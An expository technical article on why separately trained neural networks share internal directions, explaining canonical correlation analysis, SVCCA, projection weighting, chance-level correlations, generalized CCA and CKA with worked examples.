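# Why independently trained neural networks share some directions, and whether that explains which features they learn

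## What it means for networks to share a direction

Shared directions are patterns of internal activity that reappear in artificial neural networks trained separately on the same problem. A pattern that appears in every training run probably comes more from the data or the task than from chance in one run, so it is a good place to start when studying what a network has learned. The overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that if the internal structure of networks comes mainly from their data, studying networks may be a way of studying data.

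### Neurons, directions and subspaces

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear step, such as the common ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples. Researchers call the random starting point the seed. Networks that differ only in seed have the same design, data and task, and usually reach about the same accuracy.

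A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.6 times the activation of one neuron plus 0.8 times that of another. Like a single neuron, it gives one number for each input. It is called a direction because, in a space with one axis per neuron, each input is a point and the weights point along a line through the space. A subspace is the set of all directions formed by combining a given set of directions, just as combining two non-parallel arrows on a sheet of paper can reach any point on the sheet.

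Neuron 7 in one network has no particular connection with neuron 7 in another, so networks have to be compared by their responses to the same inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron by its list of activations over a fixed set of inputs, and a layer by the subspace that its neurons' lists span. Running the same 10,000 images through two networks turns every direction in either network into a list of 10,000 numbers. A list from one network can then be correlated with a list from the other, even if the networks differ in size.

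### The same information in different neurons

Suppose a layer of network A has two neurons. One measures how furry the object in a photo is (*f*) and the other how round it is (*r*), and the two properties vary independently and by equal amounts. Network B also has two neurons, which output *f* + *r* and *f* − *r*. No neuron in B matches a neuron in A, since every pair has a correlation of about 0.71, ignoring sign. Yet the sum of B's two neurons is 2*f* and their difference is 2*r*, so two directions in B match A's neurons perfectly. With 100 neurons instead of two, an even mixture of this kind can reduce every correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B to 0.1 without losing any information.

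The mixing need not affect what the network computes, because the next layer takes weighted sums anyway. If two groups of neurons span the same subspace, then for any weights on one group, there are weights on the other that produce the same sum for every input. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) builds its theory on this fact. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. The network's output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of the two layers. If we apply any rotation *O* to the first layer and its inverse to the second, the neurons in between can look completely different, but the output is *W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x*, which equals *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

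Nonlinear steps restrict this freedom. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are not interchangeable with other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Brown and colleagues tested how much the restriction matters in an image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They randomly rotated the sums entering a layer's nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained everything after it, then did the same to the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

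Some arrangements of neurons are much worse than others, but training apparently doesn't settle on a single best one. When Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks one-to-one in the best possible way, the match hardly changed as they widened the networks up to 32-fold. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Many arrangements seem to work, and the random seed helps determine which one a network ends up with.

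Something similar may hold for language models. Much of their information travels in a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results, and no ReLU acts on that total directly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models trained from different random seeds learn the same features, in that some rotation aligns their feature directions. It covers models from a two-layer transformer up to the small language model Pythia-70m. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, along one direction or several.

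Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different seeds to compute the same four functions of a single number. They plotted the most active neurons of each network over the inputs, and the curves were quite different between the two networks. They then applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the best-matching pairs of directions in two layers and gives each pair a canonical correlation between 0 and 1. The two curves in each of the top pairs almost coincide, apart from an occasional flip of sign.

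A shared direction is a direction in one network that a linear formula can predict from the activations of another, on inputs that were not used to find the formula. This standard is lenient because it allows any amount of rotating and stretching. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that several recent disputes about whether models converge arise because the two sides apply standards of different strictness. One of its cases is the linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. Different runs can learn the same subspace but stretch it differently, and the training procedure determines how each run stretches it. Such runs would be identical under CCA but might differ in the distances between inputs.

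### What recurs and what does not

Evidence that networks agree only in part predates the use of CCA to compare them. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks from different seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks were based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues matched each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. They concluded that some features recur reliably across networks, while others appear in one network and are missing from another.

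How many neurons recur across networks depends heavily on the layer. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A neuron may have no match in another network even when both networks represent the same information. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents the subspace of human faces with six neurons and another that represents it with five. Pairing the neurons one to one leaves one unmatched, although both networks cover the same subspace. They therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions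 were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand why. Their conclusion that networks share subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them is therefore best supported for the first two layers.

Wang and colleagues later looked for groups of neurons in two networks that span the same subspace, and found very little agreement in almost all convolutional layers. This result is compatible with that of Raghu and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues count a neuron only if nearly all of its activity lies in the subspace spanned by the matching neurons of the other network. If every neuron mixes shared activity with activity specific to its own network, the two networks can share directions even though no neuron meets this criterion.

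### The question and a circular answer

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used CCA to compare groups of networks trained from different seeds. In their closing discussion, they propose studying what is unique about the directions shared across seeds. They write that earlier work had shown these directions to be sufficient for the network's computation, "but the properties that make these directions special remain unknown". Google's accompanying blog post, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?*, also leaves to future work which aspects of a representation are conserved across networks. In 2015, Li and colleagues had raised a narrower question about neurons that respond to two unrelated things, such as wheels and faces. They asked whether networks learn these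 neurons consistently because they help, or whether they are imperfect features on which training happened to get stuck.

Researchers don't yet know which visual properties vision models converge on, or what drives the convergence. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and compares 162 models.

Saying that networks learn these directions because the directions are universal is circular, since "universal" here only means that different networks learn them. A canonical correlation near 1 shows that networks A and B both learned the same direction, which is the fact to be explained. Averaging the score over 162 models measures more precisely how often a direction recurs, but it doesn't explain why.

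A definition of a feature can introduce the same circularity. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and tentatively used one that ties features to the neurons of sufficiently large models. This may be a sensible way to decide what to study. But under this definition, a direction corresponds to a feature because networks learn it, so we can't explain why networks learn the direction by saying that it corresponds to a feature.

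An explanation needs a property that one can measure without the second network. One candidate is variance, meaning how much a direction's value changes from input to input within network A. Others are how often the corresponding pattern occurs in the data and how useful the direction is for the task, measured for instance by how far accuracy falls when one deletes it from A. Each property gives a prediction that can fail, unlike the circular answer. To test it, one can rank the directions in A by the property, train network B from a new seed, and check whether B also contains the high-ranking directions.

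A property could pass this test without explaining why networks share directions. Variance inside a trained network might predict sharing very well, but training produces that variance, so its origin would still need explaining. Frequency in the data, by contrast, exists before training begins. The three properties also overlap. A pattern that is common in photographs and helps to classify them may well have high variance too, so sharing that correlates with one property could be due to another. Experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed, such as making a pattern rarer without changing how well it predicts the label, are more informative than correlations.

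### Three meanings of "special"

In the 2018 question, "special" can mean that a direction recurs across networks, that the network depends on it, or that it corresponds to one understandable feature. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Two hypothetical networks each receive five readings from a building: the positions of two stairway switches, the temperature, the humidity, and whether it is Sunday. Each switch is 0 or 1 equally often, independently of the other. The lamp is on when the switches differ, and both networks always report correctly whether it is on. Network A computes the difference between the switches in an early layer, and a later layer drops the sign, leaving 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Network B computes the sum of the switches in an early layer, and a later layer checks whether it equals 1.

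- **Dependence alone.** Over the four possible switch settings, A's difference takes the values 0, −1, 1, 0 and B's sum takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2. The correlation between them is exactly zero. Delete the difference from A, and A is right only half the time. So A depends entirely on a direction that B lacks and that stands for neither switch by itself.
- **Recurrence alone.** Let the same early layer in both networks also carry a blend of temperature and humidity, to which all later layers give zero weight. The blend recurs perfectly. No answer depends on it, and it is not a single feature.
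- **Understandability alone.** Let one leftover neuron in A respond to Sundays, with no counterpart in B and no influence on the output. Its meaning is perfectly clear, and it is neither shared nor used.

Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that trained networks are similar internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories followed by a common final phase. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy but still differed internally and disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

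Mahner and colleagues measured recurrence alongside versions of the other two claims, which few studies do. They split each model's pattern of similarities between images into 50 components, rather than working with weighted sums of neurons, and scored how well each component reappeared in the other models. Human raters could make no sense of 78% of the components that recurred least, against 4% of those that recurred most. But recurrence had almost no relation to how much a component contributed to its own model's similarity pattern (a correlation of 0.01). This contribution is only a rough measure of dependence, because a component can shape the similarities between images without affecting the model's answers.

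## How canonical correlation analysis finds shared directions

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis in 1936. In one of his examples, schoolchildren each had two scores for reading (speed and power) and two for arithmetic. He looked for the weighted sum of the reading scores and the weighted sum of the arithmetic scores that correlate most strongly with each other. Karakasis and Saad (2026) tell this history in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, a tutorial on the theory of the method. To compare networks, we replace the children with inputs and the two sets of scores with the neurons of two layers.

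### From activations to matched directions

We record the activations of one layer of network A and one layer of network B on the same inputs. This gives two tables, each with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. We then subtract each column's mean so that every neuron's average activation is zero.

Applying CCA to a convolutional layer requires deciding what counts as a neuron, because the layer applies each filter at every position in the image. When Raghu and colleagues compared the same layer in two networks, they treated each filter as one neuron and each position as a further input. With 64 filters, a 16 × 16 grid of positions and 10,000 images, this gives a matrix with 64 columns and 2.56 million rows. Positions in two different layers don't correspond, so to compare different layers they treated every filter at every position as a separate neuron, which gives 16,384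 columns and only 10,000 rows. With more neurons than inputs, CCA can show perfect agreement between unrelated layers. Morcos and colleagues instead averaged each filter over all positions when they compared image classifiers.

Let *a* be a list of weights on A's neurons and *b* a list of weights on B's. Let *P* be the matrix of covariances among A's neurons, *Q* the matrix of covariances among B's, and *R* the matrix of covariances between A's neurons and B's. The correlation between the two weighted sums is

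ρ = *a*ᵀ*Rb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Pa* × *b*ᵀ*Qb*).

The numerator is the covariance of the two sums, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Doubling all the weights in *a* doesn't change ρ, so only the direction matters. CCA finds the *a* and *b* that maximize ρ.

The search is awkward in this form because neurons in the same layer correlate with each other and some vary far more than others. Whitening removes both complications. Let *F* be the inverse square root of *P*, meaning the symmetric matrix for which *FPF* is the identity matrix, and let *G* be the same for *Q*. Applying *F* to A's activations and *G* to B's produces layers in which every direction of unit length has variance 1. The covariance between a direction in A and a direction in B is then also their correlation, and the matrix

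*M* = *FRG*

holds the correlations between the whitened neurons.

The last step is to factor *M* as *UDV*ᵀ using a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into matched pairs of directions and a strength for each pair. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions in A's whitened layer, and the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions in B's. The diagonal of *D* holds the canonical correlations, from largest to smallest. Multiplying a column of *U* by *F*, and the matching column of *V* by *G*, converts them to weights on the original neurons.

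The first pair of directions, one from each layer, has the highest correlation any such pair can reach. Each later pair has the highest correlation possible for directions uncorrelated with all earlier pairs. There are as many pairs as neurons in the smaller layer, so layers of 512 and 256 neurons give 256 pairs. Each canonical direction is uncorrelated with all the others in both networks except its partner.

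Hotelling also described canonical correlations geometrically. In a space with one axis per input, each layer spans a subspace, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A correlation of 1 means an angle of zero, so the subspaces share a line. Mixing or stretching a layer's neurons in any reversible linear way doesn't change its subspace, so the canonical correlations don't change either.

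Researchers disagree about whether this invariance is desirable. Raghu and colleagues defend it by arguing that the next layer could undo any such mixing. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, report the objection that training is not invariant in this way, so a stretched layer can hold the same information and still learn differently from then on. The invariance helps identify which directions recur, because it stops differences in scale from hiding a direction that both networks contain. It also means that a high correlation does not show how prominent the direction is in either network.

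### An example with two neurons per network

Suppose *s*, *n* and *m* are three properties of the input that vary independently, each with variance 1. Network A's two neurons output *s* + 0.1*n* and *s* − 0.1*n*. Network B's two neurons output *s* + 2*m* and *m*.

Comparing single neurons misses most of the agreement. B's first neuron has variance 5, of which *s* contributes 1, so its correlation with either neuron in A is 1/√(1.01 × 5), or about 0.445. B's second neuron doesn't correlate with A at all. But *s* can be recovered exactly from either network, as half the sum of A's neurons or as B's first neuron minus twice its second.

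CCA recovers these sums from the covariances alone. Whitening turns A's neurons into (*s* + *n*)/√2 and (*s* − *n*)/√2, and B's into (*s* + *m*)/√2 and (*m* − *s*)/√2. In A, this scales *n* from a tenth of the size of *s* to the same size. Both of A's whitened neurons have a correlation of ½ with B's first and −½ with B's second, so each row of *M* is (½, −½), and the singular values of *M* are 1 and 0. For the pair of directions with a correlation of 1, undoing the whitening gives weights of (½, ½) on A's neurons and (1, −2) on B's, and both weighted sums equal *s*. The other pair is *n* in A and *m* in B, which have a correlation of 0.

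We can picture *s*, *n* and *m* as the three edges that meet in the corner of a room, with *s* vertical. A's layer is one wall and B's is the wall next to it. The two walls share the edge *s* and meet there at right angles.

Suppose A's neurons are instead 0.1*s* + *n* and 0.1*s* − *n*. The property *s* now accounts for 1% of A's variance, down from 99%, but the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0. Karakasis and Saad describe an engineering problem for which CCA is useful because its correlations don't depend on how much variance a signal accounts for. Two base stations both receive a weak signal from a phone near the boundary between their cells, along with much stronger signals from nearby phones. CCA can find the weak signal because it is the one that both stations receive, whereas a method that ranked signals by strength would discard it.

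### Reducing many correlations to one score

The simplest single number for the similarity of two layers is the mean of the canonical correlations, which is 0.5 in the example. Raghu and colleagues give a case in which the correlations don't show whether a layer's unshared directions are useful. One layer has 50 directions, and two larger layers have 200 each. Both larger layers contain all 50, but the other 150 are noise in one of them and useful in the other. CCA gives the same correlations when the small layer is compared with either larger one.

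Their remedy, SVCCA, first finds the principal components of each layer and keeps the smallest number that account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on what remains and takes the mean:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of pairs left. In the example, the principal components of A are *s*, with 99.01% of the variance, and *n*, with the rest. SVCCA therefore drops *n*. It keeps both components of B, since the larger one has only 97%. One pair remains, with a correlation of 1, and so the score is 1.

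This score depends heavily on the cutoff. If the coefficient of *n* in A rises from 0.10 to 0.11, *s* falls to 98.8% of the variance, SVCCA keeps *n*, and the score drops from 1 to 0.5. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out, SVCCA is invariant to reversible linear maps only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues also use 99% of the variance as the cutoff in their main text, but 99% of the sum of the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, in their appendix. Under the appendix's rule, A keeps both directions even when the coefficient of *n* is 0.10, because *s* has only 91% of that sum, and the score is 0.5.

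Morcos and colleagues replaced the cutoff with gradual weights. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They took the corresponding directions to be noise, which a plain mean counts as heavily as everything else. Their method, projection weighting, gives each pair a weight based on how much of network A's activity its direction accounts for:

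α̃ᵢ = |⟨*h*ᵢ, *z*₁⟩| + |⟨*h*ᵢ, *z*₂⟩| + …,

where *h*ᵢ is the list of values that the *i*-th canonical direction of A takes over the inputs, scaled to a standard length, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the lists for A's neurons, and ⟨ ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing each α̃ᵢ by their total gives weights αᵢ that sum to 1, and the score is α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + ….

In the example, *s* appears in A's two neurons with coefficients 1 and 1, and *n* with coefficients 0.1 and −0.1. Their unscaled weights are 2 and 0.2, so the score is 2/2.2, or about 0.91. If the weights come from B instead, *s* has a weight of 1 and *m* has 2 + 1 = 3, so the score is 1/4, or 0.25. The same two layers therefore score as very similar or rather dissimilar, depending on which layer the weights come from.

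| Score | A's neurons are *s* ± 0.1*n* | A's neurons are 0.1*s* ± *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlations | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Plain mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0 |
| Projection weighting, from A | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Projection weighting, from B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* also observes that projection weighting is closely related to linear regression, which helps explain the asymmetry. Regression measures how much of one layer's variance the other can predict. With A's original neurons, B predicts 99% of A's variance, but A predicts only a sixth of B's.

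Morcos and colleagues tested projection weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons, in which between 20 and 199 directions carried a common signal and the rest carried noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the common structure. SVCCA did better, and projection weighting was the most stable. But they had made the noise smaller than the signal, because they considered this typical of neural networks, and a method that favours large directions is bound to do well then. The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite case, in which the common direction is the small one.

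The choice of score also affects tests of whether variance predicts which directions recur. SVCCA removes low-variance directions before comparing networks, so if a study using it finds that shared directions have high variance, part of that finding comes from the method. Plain CCA doesn't have this problem, but it is more sensitive to noise.

### When correlations tie

If canonical correlations are equal, we can't safely read each direction that CCA returns as something both networks represent. In the earlier example of furriness *f* and roundness *r*, both canonical correlations are 1. CCA could return *f* and *r*, but it could also return (*f* + *r*)/√2 and (*f* − *r*)/√2, or any other rotation of the pair, as long as it rotates both networks' directions by the same angle. All of these solutions give correlations of 1, so the data determine only the subspace that contains furriness and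 roundness.

Near ties cause much the same problem in practice. If two correlations are 0.981 and 0.979, how the two directions mix can depend on which images were used. Many of the top correlations between trained networks may lie this close together, so the top 20 directions as a group are more trustworthy than direction 7 on its own.

When the correlations are unequal, the canonical directions are unique but not necessarily meaningful. Suppose B contains furriness and roundness plus some noise that affects only their sum. The canonical directions are then the sum and the difference. They are unique because the networks are more strongly correlated on the difference than on the sum, regardless of whether either is a single understandable property.

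Even when a pair of directions is otherwise unique, CCA does not determine its sign, because reversing both directions gives the same correlation. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses CCA to compare groups of neurons related to repetition and to sycophancy in different language models. After fitting CCA, it sets the sign of each direction by comparing the average values along that direction for two classes of examples.

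### Correlation as a trace of a hidden variable

So far, CCA only describes how well two layers agree. Bach and Jordan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, connected it to a model of where the agreement comes from. In their model, a hidden variable *z* with one or more components influences both sets of measurements:

*x*_A = *W*_A *z* + *e*_A and *x*_B = *W*_B *z* + *e*_B.

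*x*_A and *x*_B are the two layers' activations for one input, *W*_A and *W*_B describe how *z* enters each layer, and *e*_A and *e*_B are everything else. In the model, *z*, *e*_A and *e*_B are normally distributed and independent of one another, but the neurons within *e*_A may correlate in any way. Bach and Jordan proved that the best-fitting values of *W*_A and *W*_B come directly from the canonical directions and correlations. The best estimate of *z* from either layer is a weighted sum of that layer's canonical directions.

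For instance, a canonical correlation of 0.81 results if a direction in network A and its partner in network B each have a correlation of 0.9 with a component of the hidden variable *z*, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It also results if the correlation is 0.95 for A's direction and about 0.85 for B's. Both cases fit the data equally well, so CCA doesn't show which network represents the hidden variable more cleanly.

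The assumptions fit neural networks only loosely. A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it receives the same image, so *e*_A is whatever A computes that *z* leaves out, rather than random noise. The model requires this remainder to be unrelated to B's. The assumption of normal distributions is also wrong for neurons with a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. CCA still finds the most correlated directions when these assumptions fail, but there is then less reason to treat them as estimates of a common cause.

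A theorem by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos, which Karakasis and Saad present, does not assume normal distributions. It divides each layer into a common subspace and a private one, and assumes no noise. CCA recovers exactly the common subspace if each layer keeps all its common and private directions, and if no direction in the common subspace or either private subspace can be built from directions in the other two. The private subspaces need not be perpendicular. If *n* and *m* in the two-neuron example had a correlation of 0.5, the canonical correlations would be 1 and 0.5, and the first pair would still be *s*.

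Neither result identifies the hidden variable. Karakasis and Saad describe separating the factor of interest from a confounder that both sets of measurements share as an open problem. With two image classifiers, *z* could be the shape of an animal's ears or the overall brightness of the photo. Unless we know what *z* is, attributing a shared direction to it explains no more than calling the direction universal.

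### Exactly shared and partly shared

Information theory has two older definitions of what a pair of variables has in common, and they count different things as shared. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner proposed counting only what can be determined completely from either variable alone. Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with two camera systems at a road junction. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". Either system's label is enough to determine that the vehicle is a light vehicle, so that category is common to both, while the distinction between sedans and SUVs is not. Formally, the Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy, in bits, of any variable that is a function of each of the two separately.

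In 1975, Aaron Wyner instead defined common information as the least information that explains all the dependence between the variables. For example, suppose two microphones record one speaker. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, because each has its own noise, but once the voice is known, one recording provides no further information about the other. Bach and Jordan's model imposes the same independence condition on *z*.

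The two definitions can give very different values. If two normally distributed directions have a correlation of 0.99, their Gács–Körner common information is zero, because neither determines any part of the other exactly. Their Wyner common information is ½ log₂((1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99)), or about 3.8 bits. Canonical correlations between real networks rarely reach exactly 1, so two networks might share almost nothing by the Gács–Körner definition, and a claim that they share a direction is normally closer to Wyner's.

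A canonical correlation of exactly 1 guarantees that the Gács–Körner common information is positive. The reverse doesn't hold, because two layers can share something that no weighted sum reveals. In the earlier stairway example, A's difference between the switches and B's sum of them have a correlation of zero. Yet the lamp is on exactly when A's difference is not 0, and exactly when B's sum is 1. Each direction determines the state of the lamp, so the two share one bit that CCA doesn't detect.

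### More than two networks

With many networks, one can run CCA on every pair and average the scores, but a high average doesn't show that all the pairs agree on the same directions. Generalised CCA compares all the networks at once. The statistician Jon Kettenring collected five versions of it, which give identical results for two sets of measurements and different results for more. In the version called MAXVAR, one looks for a set of consensus directions *G*, uncorrelated with each other, that every network can reproduce as closely as possible:

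minimise ‖*X*₁*Q*₁ − *G*‖² + ‖*X*₂*Q*₂ − *G*‖² + … + ‖*X*ₖ*Q*ₖ − *G*‖²,

where *X*ᵢ is the table of activations of network *i*, *Q*ᵢ is a set of weights on its neurons, and *k* is now the number of networks. A single eigenvalue calculation solves this. Each consensus direction comes with an eigenvalue, which is the sum over all networks of the share of that direction's variance that the network can predict. If ten networks all contain a direction exactly, its eigenvalue is 10. If only one of them contains it and the others can't predict it at all, the eigenvalue is 1.

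Adding another network can also break ties. Let network C have the neurons *s* + *m* and *s* − *m*. Its canonical correlations with B from the earlier example are both 1, so CCA can't separate *s* from *m*. Adding network A, which contains *s* but not *m*, gives eigenvalues of 3 for *s*, 2 for *m* and 1 for *n*. All three directions are now unique and ordered by how many networks contain them.

Another of the five versions, SUMCOR, maximises the sum of the correlations over all pairs of networks and needs a step-by-step search. *MOSAIC* (2026) uses MAXVAR and SUMCOR to map the outputs of a collection of pathology-image models into a common space. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) also uses the directions themselves, to transform and select representations, whereas SVCCA and projection weighting measure similarity.

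If common information is defined as what every network determines exactly, adding a network to the comparison can reduce it but never increase it. The opposite holds if it is defined as the information needed to explain all the dependence among the networks. A direction that is "universal" in the strict sense is therefore universal only among the networks compared so far, and adding another network could rule it out.

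Using more sets of measurements makes the common subspace easier to isolate. Karakasis and Saad give an example with 1,000 inputs, 10 common directions and 800 private directions in each set. With five sets, the private parts are too large to identify the common subspace. A sixth set makes identification possible, because a private direction then has to recur in all six to pass as common. MAXVAR doesn't always benefit from the extra sets. In experiments by Sørensen and colleagues, which the tutorial also reports, it failed to find the common subspace when each set was approximately low-rank, meaning that most of its variation lay in a few directions. A method that first fixed the number of meaningful directions in each set, and then looked for their intersection, succeeded.

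## How much agreement arises by chance

The worked examples so far used the true covariances between neurons. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of inputs, and CCA picks the weights that give the highest correlation on those inputs. With hundreds of weights to adjust on each side, CCA can find strong correlations between layers that have nothing in common.

### Matches in pure noise

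Suppose two layers, A and B, each have 512 neurons that output independent random numbers, and we record them for 2,000 inputs. If we predict one neuron in A from a weighted sum of all the neurons in B, each of B's neurons accounts by chance for about 1/2,000 of the variance. Together they account for 26%, which is a correlation of 0.51. CCA finds an even higher correlation because it also adjusts the 512 weights on A's side.

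In Hotelling's geometric picture, two layers must share some directions if there are too few inputs. Two planes through the same point in a room share at least a line, because the room has only three dimensions. In a space with one axis for each of *n* inputs, two layers of *k* neurons must similarly share at least 2*k* − *n* dimensions. If each layer has 512 neurons, at least 24 canonical correlations are exactly 1 with 1,000 inputs, and all 512 are exactly 1 with 512 inputs, whatever the networks compute.

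Once there are more than 2*k* inputs, the chance correlations fall below 1, but they can still be high. Wachter worked out their distribution in 1980, and Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, give the result for independent, normally distributed data. Let *a* = *k*/*n* be below one half, and let *k* and *n* grow in proportion. The largest squared canonical correlation then approaches

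4*a*(1 − *a*).

If the layers have different widths, with ratios *a* and *b* of neurons to inputs, the limit is (√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √(*b*(1 − *a*)))², provided *a* + *b* is below 1. For two unrelated layers of 512 neurons, Wachter's distribution gives these values:

| Inputs | *k*/*n* | Largest correlation | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.256 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.102 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
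| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Chance agreement shrinks slowly. Once inputs greatly outnumber neurons, halving the largest correlation takes about four times as many inputs.

The smaller correlations are inflated too. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, simulated two independent sets of variables, one of 100 and one of 150, with 500 observations. All the true correlations are zero, but Wachter's formula predicts measured values between about 0.12 and 0.86, and the simulated histogram follows the predicted curve. They warn that, with this many variables, canonical correlations well above zero do not imply that two data sets are related.

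The result holds even when neurons within a layer are correlated, because whitening removes those correlations, and it doesn't require exactly normal distributions. It does require independent inputs, which matters for convolutional layers. If every position in an image counts as a separate input, as in the earlier example with 2.56 million rows, the rows contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring positions look alike. Using *n* = 2.56 million in the formula would therefore greatly underestimate the chance level.

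### When part of the agreement is real

Noise also distorts the correlations of directions that the networks do share. Bao and colleagues studied layers that share a few directions and are otherwise unrelated. For two layers of equal width, their formula simplifies to

measured correlation ≈ (1 − *a*)ρ + *a*/ρ,

where ρ is the true correlation. With 512 neurons and 2,000 inputs, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.95, and one of 0.7 appears as 0.89, barely above the 0.87 that pure noise produces. One can solve the formula for ρ to correct the measured value.

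The correction works only if ρ is larger than √(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is 0.59 with 2,000 inputs and 0.23 with 10,000. Below that threshold, the largest measured correlation is the same as it would be without any shared direction. In one of Bao and colleagues' simulations, with layers of 500 and 1,000 variables and 5,000 observations, the weakest of four shared directions had a true correlation of 0.4. Its measured correlation was about 0.71, the largest that noise alone would produce. A canonical correlation at the noise level is therefore poor evidence that two networks don't share a direction. These formulas assume only a handful of shared directions, and trained networks may share hundreds, so the formulas are a rough guide for them.

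SVCCA reduces chance agreement by leaving CCA fewer directions to match. With 2,000 inputs, keeping 50 principal components of each layer lowers the largest chance correlation from 0.87 to about 0.31.

### Why the invariance of CCA has a cost

CCA, a measure of similarity between layers, is unaffected by any reversible linear mixing of a layer's neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activation patterns are linearly independent in each layer.

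To prove this, let *X* and *Y* be the activation tables of two such layers, each with *n* rows and *p* columns, where *p* is at least *n*. Add rows to *X* until it becomes an invertible *p* × *p* matrix *X*′, and do the same to *Y* to get *Y*′. The matrix *A* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′ is invertible and *XA* = *Y*, so a reversible mixing of the first layer's neurons turns it into the second layer. A measure that ignores such mixing must therefore give both layers the same score when it compares them with any third layer *Z*, even if one comes from a trained network and the other from a random number generator.

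More inputs would solve this in principle, but some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images. The paper therefore proposes a measure that ignores rotations of a layer, and changes in its overall scale, but does respond when some directions are stretched more than others. This measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of similarities between inputs, one from each network. In its linear form it needs only the covariance matrices from the previous section, *P* among A's neurons, *Q* among B's and *R* between the two:

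CKA = ‖*R*‖² / (‖*P*‖ ‖*Q*‖),

where ‖*R*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *R*.

We can see how CKA differs from CCA by writing both in terms of principal components. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the correlation between the *i*-th component of A and the *j*-th component of B, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their variances. Then, summing over all pairs of components,

mean squared canonical correlation = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ² / *k*,

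CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²),

where *k* is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. CCA counts every pair of components equally, and CKA counts each in proportion to both variances. In the two-neuron example, A's neurons were *s* ± 0.1*n* and B's were *s* + 2*m* and *m*. CKA is 0.17, even though both networks contain *s* exactly, because *s* makes up only a sixth of B's variance. If A's neurons are 0.1*s* ± *n*, CKA falls to 0.002, while the canonical correlations remain 1 and 0. A low CKA score is therefore compatible with a perfectly shared direction. CKA also returns one number for the whole layer and doesn't identify any directions.

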